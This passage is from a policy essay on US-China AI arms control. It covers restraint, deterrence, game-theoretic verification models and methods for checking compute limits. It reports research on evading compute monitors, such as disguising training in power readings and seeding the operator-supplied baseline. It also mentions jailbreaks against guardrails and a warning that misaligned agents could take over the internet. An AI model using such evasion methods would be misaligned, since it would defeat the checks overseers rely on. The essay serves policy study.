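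Ferguson also argues that restraint would suit the United States, which has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024 and can hardly afford an arms race. Slowing down might set the country back less than American officials fear. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies follow close behind American ones, learning from their outputs, their published ideas and the training materials that become cheaper a few months later. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to copy. A cut in American compute would probably shrink the lead without ending it.

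If this is right, the United States can risk going first. But the article uses the point to argue that the country could regulate its companies without any agreement with China, so one-sided restraint need not lead to the treaty Ferguson wants.

### Widening the lead first

McGuire, who has worked on both arms control with Russia and AI policy towards China, would reverse Ferguson's order. He wants talks limited to safety, excluding export controls, and "maximum pressure" at the same time. The United States would stop Chinese companies from buying, smuggling or renting its chips, and its lead would grow from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that China would value even modest limits on American models only once it was that far behind. It would then also keep its promises, he argues, because it would fear that the Americans could detect and punish a breach.

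McGuire bases his view of China partly on the 2024 talks in Geneva, where he says the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also notes that nuclear negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis. (Both countries signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica, but neither gave up much by signing.) China has never been through such a crisis with the United States, and McGuire does not want to wait for one.

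Anthropic's May paper similarly favours locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in the chip rules and stopping distillation. The company says that a close race would push companies in both countries to skip safety tests, and that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would profit from this policy. But Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress also want a longer lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they argue that it would allow more time to manage risks and give the United States more leverage in negotiations.

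The example partly supports McGuire. Suppose Chinese leaders think that racing adds only one percentage point of danger, and would give up five points of their share to avoid it. If they had a 20 percent chance of winning, they would refuse any share below 15 percent, but if they had a 5 percent chance, they would accept almost any share. The Safeguard vote also suggests that pressure can get a rival to negotiate.

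However, pressure also changes the leader's calculation. As its chance of winning rises from 80 to 95 percent, the smallest share it will accept rises from 40 to 55. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman 2026), McGuire says a close race makes it politically hard for an American president to slow down. But a president with a long lead might still not want to. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and in practice they seemed to want as large a lead as possible. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts", which someone could also say with a lead of 24 months.

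In 1972 the United States gave up most of its planned missile defences in return for Soviet limits, whereas McGuire would have it refuse to discuss chip controls at all. China would have to accept those controls and negotiate about something else.

A longer lead might also come too late. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned in September that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei wants the lead to stay as large as possible during the proposed slowdown and thinks an agreement on a global pause is unlikely.

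The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares that plan with a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to catch up. This pattern ends when the laggard raises its estimate of the harm a catastrophe would do, not when its chip supply is cut. On that reasoning, sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing could do more for an agreement than another round of chip controls.

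### The objection to second place

To Beijing, the plans to slow AI and the plans to widen the American lead look like one policy. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the Global Times as saying that Amodei's proposal was meant to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and shut China out of AI governance. McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think that the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline.

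China has acted on this view before. In 1963 it denounced as a fraud the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and in October 1964 it carried out such a test with its first bomb. It has long refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

The objection is reasonable if a limit would freeze each country at its present level. An American lead of seven months would become permanent, and the United States could still break the agreement later from a stronger position. A Chinese negotiator would want something in return, most obviously access to chips, the concession McGuire and Anthropic least want to make.

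The two countries may have somewhat different goals for AI, which could make an agreement easier. In testimony to Congress in April, the China analyst Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI widely across the economy rather than pursue artificial general intelligence. If so, a limit on the most powerful models might do China little harm, provided it could keep expanding the use of the models it already has. But Chinese companies are still trying to build the most advanced models.

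A single ceiling, set above what either country can build today, would address the Chinese objection more directly. American companies would reach it first and have to wait there while Chinese companies caught up. China would not have to accept an inferior position, but the United States would be agreeing to lose its lead. This is the equal split in the example, which a leader signs at 80 percent and refuses at 95 percent.

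## Whether compliance could be checked

The United States and China would each want proof that the other was keeping to any agreed limit. Inspectors could supply some, but they might also learn where a country's data centres are, how to disable them and how its engineers train models. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem, the transparency-security tradeoff, is the main obstacle to limiting weapons of any kind. A deal needs enough monitoring to catch cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected country, and sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

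### Coe and Vaynman's model

In each period of the model, states A and B divide something valuable. B can invest in new weapons, which would force A to concede more later, and A cannot be sure whether B is doing so. Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates it or responds with war or its own build-up. Both responses count as "conflict". A deal would spare both states the losses from arming and conflict.

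If state A's satellites and spies can catch state B cheating, the two can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to allow monitoring, and the deal must meet two conditions.

Transparency: δ[λ + τ_o(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W_n^B − V_p^B]

Security: 1 + δW_o^A − k + δ[λW_n^B + (1 − λ)V_c^B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the value of the next period relative to this one. It is below 1, and the stakes over all periods add up to 1/(1 − δ).
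- k is what one period's investment in arms costs B, and λ is the chance that it succeeds.
- τ_o is the chance that A detects the investment while B is open to monitoring.
- W_n^B is what B would get from conflict once it had the new weapons.
- W_o^A is what A would get from conflict while B was open to monitoring.
- V_c^B is what B gets without a deal, closed to monitoring.
- V_p^A and V_p^B are what the two states get after A catches B cheating and punishes it.
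- S is 1/(1 − δ) − V_p^A − V_p^B, the amount the two states save by keeping the deal.

The left side of the transparency condition is what B risks losing by cheating. The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the gain from new weapons times the chance of getting them, minus the cost. A finds out about the cheating either because monitoring catches the attempt or because B succeeds and reveals the weapons to get better terms.

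The security condition concerns open betrayal. A could use what the inspections revealed to attack or out-arm B, and B could expel the inspectors and start arming. If the most A could get by doing so, plus the most B could get, exceeds the total stakes, no division of the gains will keep both in the deal. The 1 on the left is the current period's stake, which they have already divided.

In an invented example, δ is 0.9, so the total stakes are 10. Arming reduces B's payoff by 0.1 per period, succeeds one time in ten, and would raise B's value from conflict from 3 to 6. Without a deal, A would get about 6.47 and B would get 3, so S is about 0.53. A then needs at least a 29 percent chance of detecting each attempt. B can safely allow inspections that good if they raise A's value from conflict to 5, but the security condition fails if they raise it to 7.

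In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would learn of any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. But Coe and Vaynman assume that the other state cannot gain much before the inspecting state has time to react. That may not hold for AI if one training run of a few weeks produces a decisive ability.

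The model is tested on three settings whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The first is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and a search of his palaces would have shown how to attack him. He had reason to worry because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

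Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could count them. They did not agree on limits for armies or aircraft. France wanted inspectors for those, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were.

Most agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union covered weapons that satellites could count. The main exception in the study is the 1987 treaty that banned ground-launched medium-range missiles. American negotiators first asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories, so the two governments settled for narrower inspections. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed any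 container large enough to hold a banned missile, while their counterparts did similar work in Utah.

Coe and Vaynman make a good case that the tradeoff mattered in all three settings, though politics affected how severe it looked. Soviet leaders accepted inspectors in the 1980s partly because they had concluded that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than military secrets. Opening the same factories therefore seemed less risky than before.

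### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect an underground explosion from far away but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Mark Daley, who recounts the episode in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

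If 50 ambiguous tremors occurred in a year and one was a secret test, inspectors choosing at random would have a 6 percent chance of finding it with three visits and 14 percent with seven. They would do better by going to the most suspicious sites, and a government considering a secret test would have to worry about being caught by chance. Even three visits would therefore have been of some use, though seven would not have guaranteed finding the test.

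The Soviet government saw every visit as an opportunity for espionage. Khrushchev also believed that American officials had hinted that three visits would be enough, and he felt misled when they asked for more. The negotiators also disagreed on procedures, and in the end they left out underground tests. The treaty they signed that August covered only tests in the atmosphere, space and the sea, where each country could detect explosions by itself. The two countries then carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

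### Daley's reference case

Daley uses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to ask how the same problems would arise with AI. Anyone planning a training run above a set amount of compute on covered types of chip would have to declare it in advance and let a joint body monitor it. Both countries could still train models of any size, but each would have advance notice of the other's large runs.

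National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and would ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

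Daley assumes that both governments want this warning, which is plausible if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to announce its next large training run. Other countries with large numbers of chips would also have to cooperate.

Training is one of the easier things to monitor, because it takes a large building full of chips. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions would be far harder to check, because measuring power use can't determine whether an officer or a program ordered a strike.

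### How long a hidden run would take

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations makes a useful test. From 2023 to early 2025, American companies had to report training runs above that size to their government. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, but in training it does about 4 × 10¹⁴ of useful work, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. On 100,000 chips the run would take

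10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The chips alone would draw around 70 megawatts (MW). Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put the total with servers, networking and other equipment at about 150 MW. Nvidia rates its own H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts for eight chips, which comes to about 130 MW for 100,000. Smaller sites use less power but take longer:

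| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 to 150 MW | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | 289 days | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | 7.9 years | 29 days |

To conceal a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a cheating government would have to hide a very large site for a month or a medium-sized one for most of a year. But better algorithms reduce the computation required. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a site with 10,000 chips could reach in 36 days the performance that takes it 289 days today.

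Companies do not publish the size of their largest training runs of 2026. Epoch estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, so the biggest runs have probably been above the threshold for some time. An agreement with this threshold would probably give warning of the largest runs but would not cover a capable model trained with less compute.

Negotiators could choose a lower limit, which would cover more of the models that matter but be far harder to enforce. Four published treaty proposals set their strict limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. At 10²⁴, a thousand chips could finish a forbidden training run in a month, in a building that draws about 1 MW.

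### Counting the chips

An inventory would list how many AI chips each country has and where they are. Compiling one is feasible because nearly all the chips come from TSMC and only three firms make the special memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and that a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

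The chips already in use are more of a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's count of 20.2 million, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to their owners. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China and 3.4 million elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for, ten times as many as the 29-day run needs. The large data centres Epoch located from public sources house only about 15 percent of the world's chips.

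Neither government has agreed to an official registry. For China, it would have to cover chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories produce, as well as American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Each government would also learn from the registry how much compute its rival had. If the registry gave addresses, either government could use it to choose targets for sabotage, which is the kind of military benefit that raises W_o^A in the model.

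### Satellites and power meters

Satellites already photograph data centres, without the inspected country having to reveal anything new. Analysts look mainly at the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers or chillers would be unusual on an ordinary building of that size. One automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

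The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less helpful for smaller sites, since even a steady 10 MW could belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site of 10,000 chips would usually be found if its operator made no effort to hide it, but that nobody could rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

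Such a site would more likely be underground or inside a disguised factory than under the sea. Teague and colleagues found that power and cooling would be manageable on the seabed but repairs would not. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. Many common faults in such clusters need a technician to unplug or clean something.

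At a known data centre, inspectors could look for training runs by attaching a meter to the power supply. During a large training run, power use rises and falls about once a second, as the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Power use has no such regular rhythm when chips are answering users' questions. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. The program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and needed only two readings per second.

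They then tried eight ways to hide the training. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously, which hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, this method also took 93 to 267 percent more compute to produce an equally good model. The results are encouraging, but the power readings came from a simulation, and other machines with a regular cycle can trigger false alarms.

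Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related method on a real chip. A probe clamped around a power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned what the permitted work looked like, then flagged anything different. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

The weak point was the sample of permitted work, which the operator has to supply. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training (18 five-second windows) to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The program then missed every window of one disguised training run and raised no extra alarms that might have alerted inspectors. The test also used a single chip and a very small model.

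A meter is better at detecting training than at measuring the amount of training, which Daley's agreement would require. The energy each operation uses depends on the numbers being processed and their format. If an honest job could take from 80 to 100 units of energy, an operator who does it with 80 has 20 left for secret work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on A100 chips, the predecessor of the H100, to show that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 percent of the machine's capacity. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of capacity, because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

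If the 41 percent figure held for 100,000 H100 chips running at peak speed, the share of computing that could escape notice would be enough for 10²⁶ operations in four weeks. A real training run would be slower. The strictest extra checks, which included re-running the declared work, cut that share to 5.9 percent, so the same number of operations would take more than six months.

### Logs of the data entering and leaving

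Inspectors could use hashes to find out what a cluster is computing without reading its data. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a piece of data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would send inspectors hashes of everything that passed, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would re-run the work and report only whether it complied. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding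 at least one false record.

The device also splits the light in the optical cables, so the operator can see exactly what the inspectors receive. Neither country has to trust a chip that the other made. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, but so far the device is only a design.

The logs would reveal if an operator sent the results of secret work out through the cables, but they would not directly stop the work. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive, so the site would still need guards and searches at the door. Checking the work by re-running it is also difficult, because the same calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results each time.

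### Chips that report on themselves

Part of the necessary technology is already on sale. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into each H100, and the chip can use the key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Cloud customers use this process, called attestation, to check that nobody has tampered with their work. Under an arms control agreement, chips could keep signed records of how many operations they perform for each training run.

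A state suspected of cheating would own the chips and would have years to open them in a laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that today's attestation still falls well short of what would be needed to withstand a state with physical access to the chips.

China would also have to trust an American manufacturer. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. American officials would presumably be just as suspicious of records signed by Huawei's chips.

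A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. It shows mathematically that a computer carried out a particular calculation, without revealing the data, and anyone can check it no matter who made the chip. An article in Lawfare argues that such techniques would let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that producing the proofs takes a lot of computation, whereas secure areas on a chip are fast but require trust in the vendor. Even a perfect proof that an operator did the declared work would not show what other chips were doing.

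### Inspectors and insiders

If the records were inconsistent, Daley's secretariat would ask for managed access, a visit under rules that protect unrelated secrets. Inspectors might count the racks and compare serial numbers while the screens stayed covered. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked under similar rules for decades, but no equivalent exists for frontier AI.

These visits could settle many doubts, but they also carry the greatest risk of leaks. The same cluster may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency. An expert could learn from the wiring alone how a laboratory organises its training, which is one of its most valuable secrets.

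Some proposals would simplify the visits by restricting the machines. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let the treaty body limit the speed of connections between chips, so that the chips could run existing models but not train large new ones. That could work for a ban on training, but it makes less sense for Daley's agreement, which allows any declared run.

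People are another source of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. An engineer in a secret Chinese military project would take an enormous risk by talking to a foreign inspector.

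If six layers of verification each missed half of all violations, and their failures were independent, together they would miss only one in 64. But a hidden site would defeat several layers at once, because it would have no network tap, power meter or chips reporting to the secretariat. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten regard finding unknown sites as the hardest part of verification, and the part that gets harder fastest as the threshold falls.

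### Whether better monitoring also leaks more

Many researchers expect technology to weaken the transparency-security tradeoff. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they warn that a cheater could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Coe and Vaynman also argue that better sensors, trusted third-party inspectors and more open societies should make arms control easier.

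Daley calls this "only half of the ledger". Software that finds a forbidden training run in a mass of data can also find other information there. Repeated reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computers are. Even a narrow report could help a rival predict the next model when combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers. The inspected country must also consider what future AI systems might infer from data that inspectors store today.

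In the model, better technology raises both τ_o, the chance of catching a cheat, and W_o^A, what the inspecting state could gain in a conflict. A deal gets easier only if the inspected country can let τ_o rise without letting W_o^A rise too far. The published experiments mostly measure detection, so there is little evidence on how much a rival could learn from the same readings. But the danger of leaking secrets is real, because researchers have reconstructed the structure of an AI model from the magnetic field around a chip.

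The power-meter results suggest that the tradeoff may be milder in some cases than Daley fears. Two readings per second for a whole building are enough to recognise the rhythm of training but contain far less detail than the roughly 200,000 readings per second that Kimpson took from one chip. Negotiators could choose a crude meter, much as they chose the X-ray machine for missile containers. Daley wants every method to have this property, which he calls filterability, so that the inspected country can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on.

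Information about timing is harder to filter out. A yes-or-no answer at the end of each year would reveal almost nothing except whether the laboratory had complied, but it could come eleven months after a 29-day training run had finished. Weekly answers would come soon enough to matter, but they would also show a rival when the laboratory was busy.

An article in the German IPG-Journal argues that politics matters more than any of this. It notes that American and Russian inspectors never saw all of each other's nuclear arsenals under the New START treaty, yet both governments accepted the arrangement for years. Huawei, by contrast, opened a centre in Brussels where outsiders could examine its source code, but many European countries still refused to use its 5G equipment. Examining the code could not remove some of their concerns, such as what a later software update might do. AI models also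 change through updates, so a government that distrusted its rival enough could reject almost any test result as out of date.

### Advice from nuclear verification

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and James McKeon, who both come from the nuclear field, also say that the main obstacles to checking nuclear agreements have been political. They caution AI researchers against confusing two kinds of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country is not diverting material from civilian nuclear energy to weapons. Arms control inspectors check whether two rivals are keeping an agreement with each other, and their methods vary with the agreement. Daley's agreement calls for the second kind.

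Panda and McKeon advise governments to avoid worst-case thinking. A government that insists on ruling out every imaginable form of cheating will find no agreement good enough, and the 1963 talks show how even a modest difference over inspections can contribute to failure. They also advise negotiators to take tedious definitions seriously. For AI, negotiators would have to decide whether ten linked runs of 10²⁵ operations count as one run of 10²⁶, and whether later training of a finished model adds to its total.

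They want experts to start the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange among verification specialists. The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent. A 1974 treaty had limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring their own instruments to its test site and measure a nuclear explosion there. The two governments brought the treaty into force in 1990, with new rules for verification.

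A trial for AI could be much cheaper. American and Chinese engineers could set up a small cluster in a third country, let one team hide a training run on it, and see whether the other team could detect it with its meters. Neither team would have to bring a valuable model. Some of the contacts already exist, since *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper published in late November on how the two countries might verify AI commitments, was written jointly by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. In public, Bessent has so far gone no further than an exchange of methods for testing models before release.

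## Joint limits on the spread of powerful models to others

When Bessent first described the AI talks in May 2026, he wanted them to keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors. Diplomats call this non-proliferation. It would leave the United States and China free to build whatever models they liked but stop others from getting them.

The United States and China may find it easier to agree to keep powerful models from others than to limit their own. When two rivals limit each other, a concession by one helps the other, so they argue over terms and inspections. If they only keep a weapon from third parties, their relative strength stays the same, neither has to open its laboratories to the other, and most of the burden falls on countries outside the negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, four years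 before they agreed to limit their own missiles.

### The nuclear bargain of 1968

Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) explains the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty as collusion between the superpowers. Each had seen how an ally with its own bomb could weaken an alliance. France tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, and China tested one in 1964 after falling out with Moscow. A superpower that acted alone to stop another ally from getting the bomb would bear the whole burden, and its rival could exploit the quarrel. By acting together, the two could share the burden and trust each other not to take advantage.

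Even together, the two superpowers lacked the resources to coerce every state. In Coe and Vaynman's account, they forced a few states to comply, while most joined voluntarily under a "grand bargain". States were more willing to give up the bomb if they expected the superpowers to keep it from their neighbours too.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but could not help others acquire them. Every other member promised not to make or accept nuclear weapons. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

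Members without nuclear weapons must also declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check the accounts, measure the stocks, and install seals and cameras. They aim to detect the loss of about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers to accept these inspections.

Diplomats from 187 countries attended the 2000 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Grand Nuclear Bargain* (2000). India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. At least three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) obtained nuclear weapons after the treaty came into force, according to *American Affairs*.

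More than 30 countries have explored acquiring nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. Bell (2023) lists West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among those that the United States coerced or persuaded to stop. The superpowers sometimes worked together. In August 1977 Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from several governments stopped the test. South Africa still secretly built six bombs, which it later dismantled.

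The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with France and China explains the collusion. In Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the approach of nuclear parity, which pushed both superpowers to stabilise Europe. To secure the treaty, the United States dropped a plan for a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several member countries, including West Germany.

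### Ferguson's proposal

Ferguson wants the United States and China to use their "duopoly on advanced AI" to create a regime like the nuclear treaty's for models at the level of Mythos, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. He also wants a binding agreement among companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026) also raises the nuclear treaty as a possible template for AI.

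Ferguson does not work out the details. At a minimum, the two governments would need a test for whether a model is "Mythos-level", a ban on publishing the weights of any model that met it, and protection against theft. They would also need rules for hosted models, which customers use through a company's servers without receiving the weights. Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes Anthropic's Fable as a version of Mythos with guardrails that make it refuse certain requests. People often get past such guardrails with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The two governments would also have to persuade or force other countries not to build or publish Mythos-level models.

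A ban on publishing model weights would be easy to monitor, since anyone can see when a company posts them. Theft or a secret gift to an ally would be much harder to detect, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can find a shortfall when someone takes plutonium.

Copying a model also takes far less time and equipment than making bomb material. To produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, a country would have to run roughly 5,000 basic centrifuges for about a year. The weights of a very large model take up about two terabytes and would download in less than five hours over a one-gigabit connection. Running the model would take about 30 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal could rent that many, and no inspector searching for large data centres would notice them.

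Training a powerful model is much harder than copying one, so Washington and Beijing could achieve a lot by controlling a handful of companies. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that without a cartel, more suppliers enter the nuclear market and compete. A cartel for AI would have to cover chips as well as models, and it would weaken as algorithms improved. At the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024, the compute needed for a given ability falls by 90% in a little over two years, whereas uranium enrichment has never become easier nearly that quickly.

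### Six to eighteen months

According to Ferguson, Anthropic estimated that open-source models, foreign programs and uncontrolled actors would match Mythos within six to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027 counting from the announcement in April 2026. Ferguson thought in June that a model from an American rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, might already be as good.

Chinese companies have taken longer. Kimi K3, released in July, fell well short of the best American models in British and American tests of cyber capabilities. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) quotes an analyst who said in November that Chinese models were reportedly narrowing this gap. No published test seems to show a downloadable model matching Mythos Preview yet. Eight months after the announcement, Anthropic's estimate still looks reasonable, and little time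 may remain.

Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers have already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

The nuclear treaty took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to come into force. An AI treaty on that schedule would arrive long after Mythos-level ability had spread. The two governments could instead set a threshold that rose as the best models improved, and keep the weights of each new generation unpublished for perhaps a year. This would only delay proliferation, but the delay would give maintainers time to repair their software. It would help less against engineered viruses, because vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute than software patches.

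### What China would have to stop publishing

A ban on publishing model weights would mostly hurt China. The strongest American models are already closed, so American companies would lose little. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) argues that publishing them has won Chinese companies users, trust and recognition around the world.

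Many of those users are outside China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten built Rakuten AI 3.0 on DeepSeek V3, partly with government funding, and that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. Beijing could not recall the DeepSeek and Qwen weights already released, so it could only hold back later versions.

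If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, they would lose an advantage over American competitors. A non-proliferation deal would therefore change the balance between the two countries, which weakens the main reason for expecting it to be easy. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to American chips or freedom to sell hosted models in Western markets. It might at least insist that American companies restrict access to their own hosted models.

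Beijing has its own reasons to restrict the publication of model weights, since attackers can use Chinese models against China too. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026) that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. Exporters would need a licence for the weights and private know-how of a large model that passed any one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk compares them with existing models:

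- Training used at least 10²⁶ operations. By ChinaTalk's count, no released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, another name for weights. Four Chinese models qualify, including Kimi K3.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, safety or number of uses. This could cover many models, because the ministries have not said which rankings count.

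The draft would also ban the export of certain AI systems that write and disguise malicious code, and require a licence for software that helps find vulnerabilities. These provisions come closest to Ferguson's Mythos-level rule. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the scope of the controls is still unsettled, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a general model that is good at hacking.

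There is a large exception for open source. According to the commerce ministry's explanation, which IT之家 published in full, open-source releases of AI technology would get automatic licences, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Technologies on the banned list presumably would not get the automatic licence. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through Chinese companies' servers.

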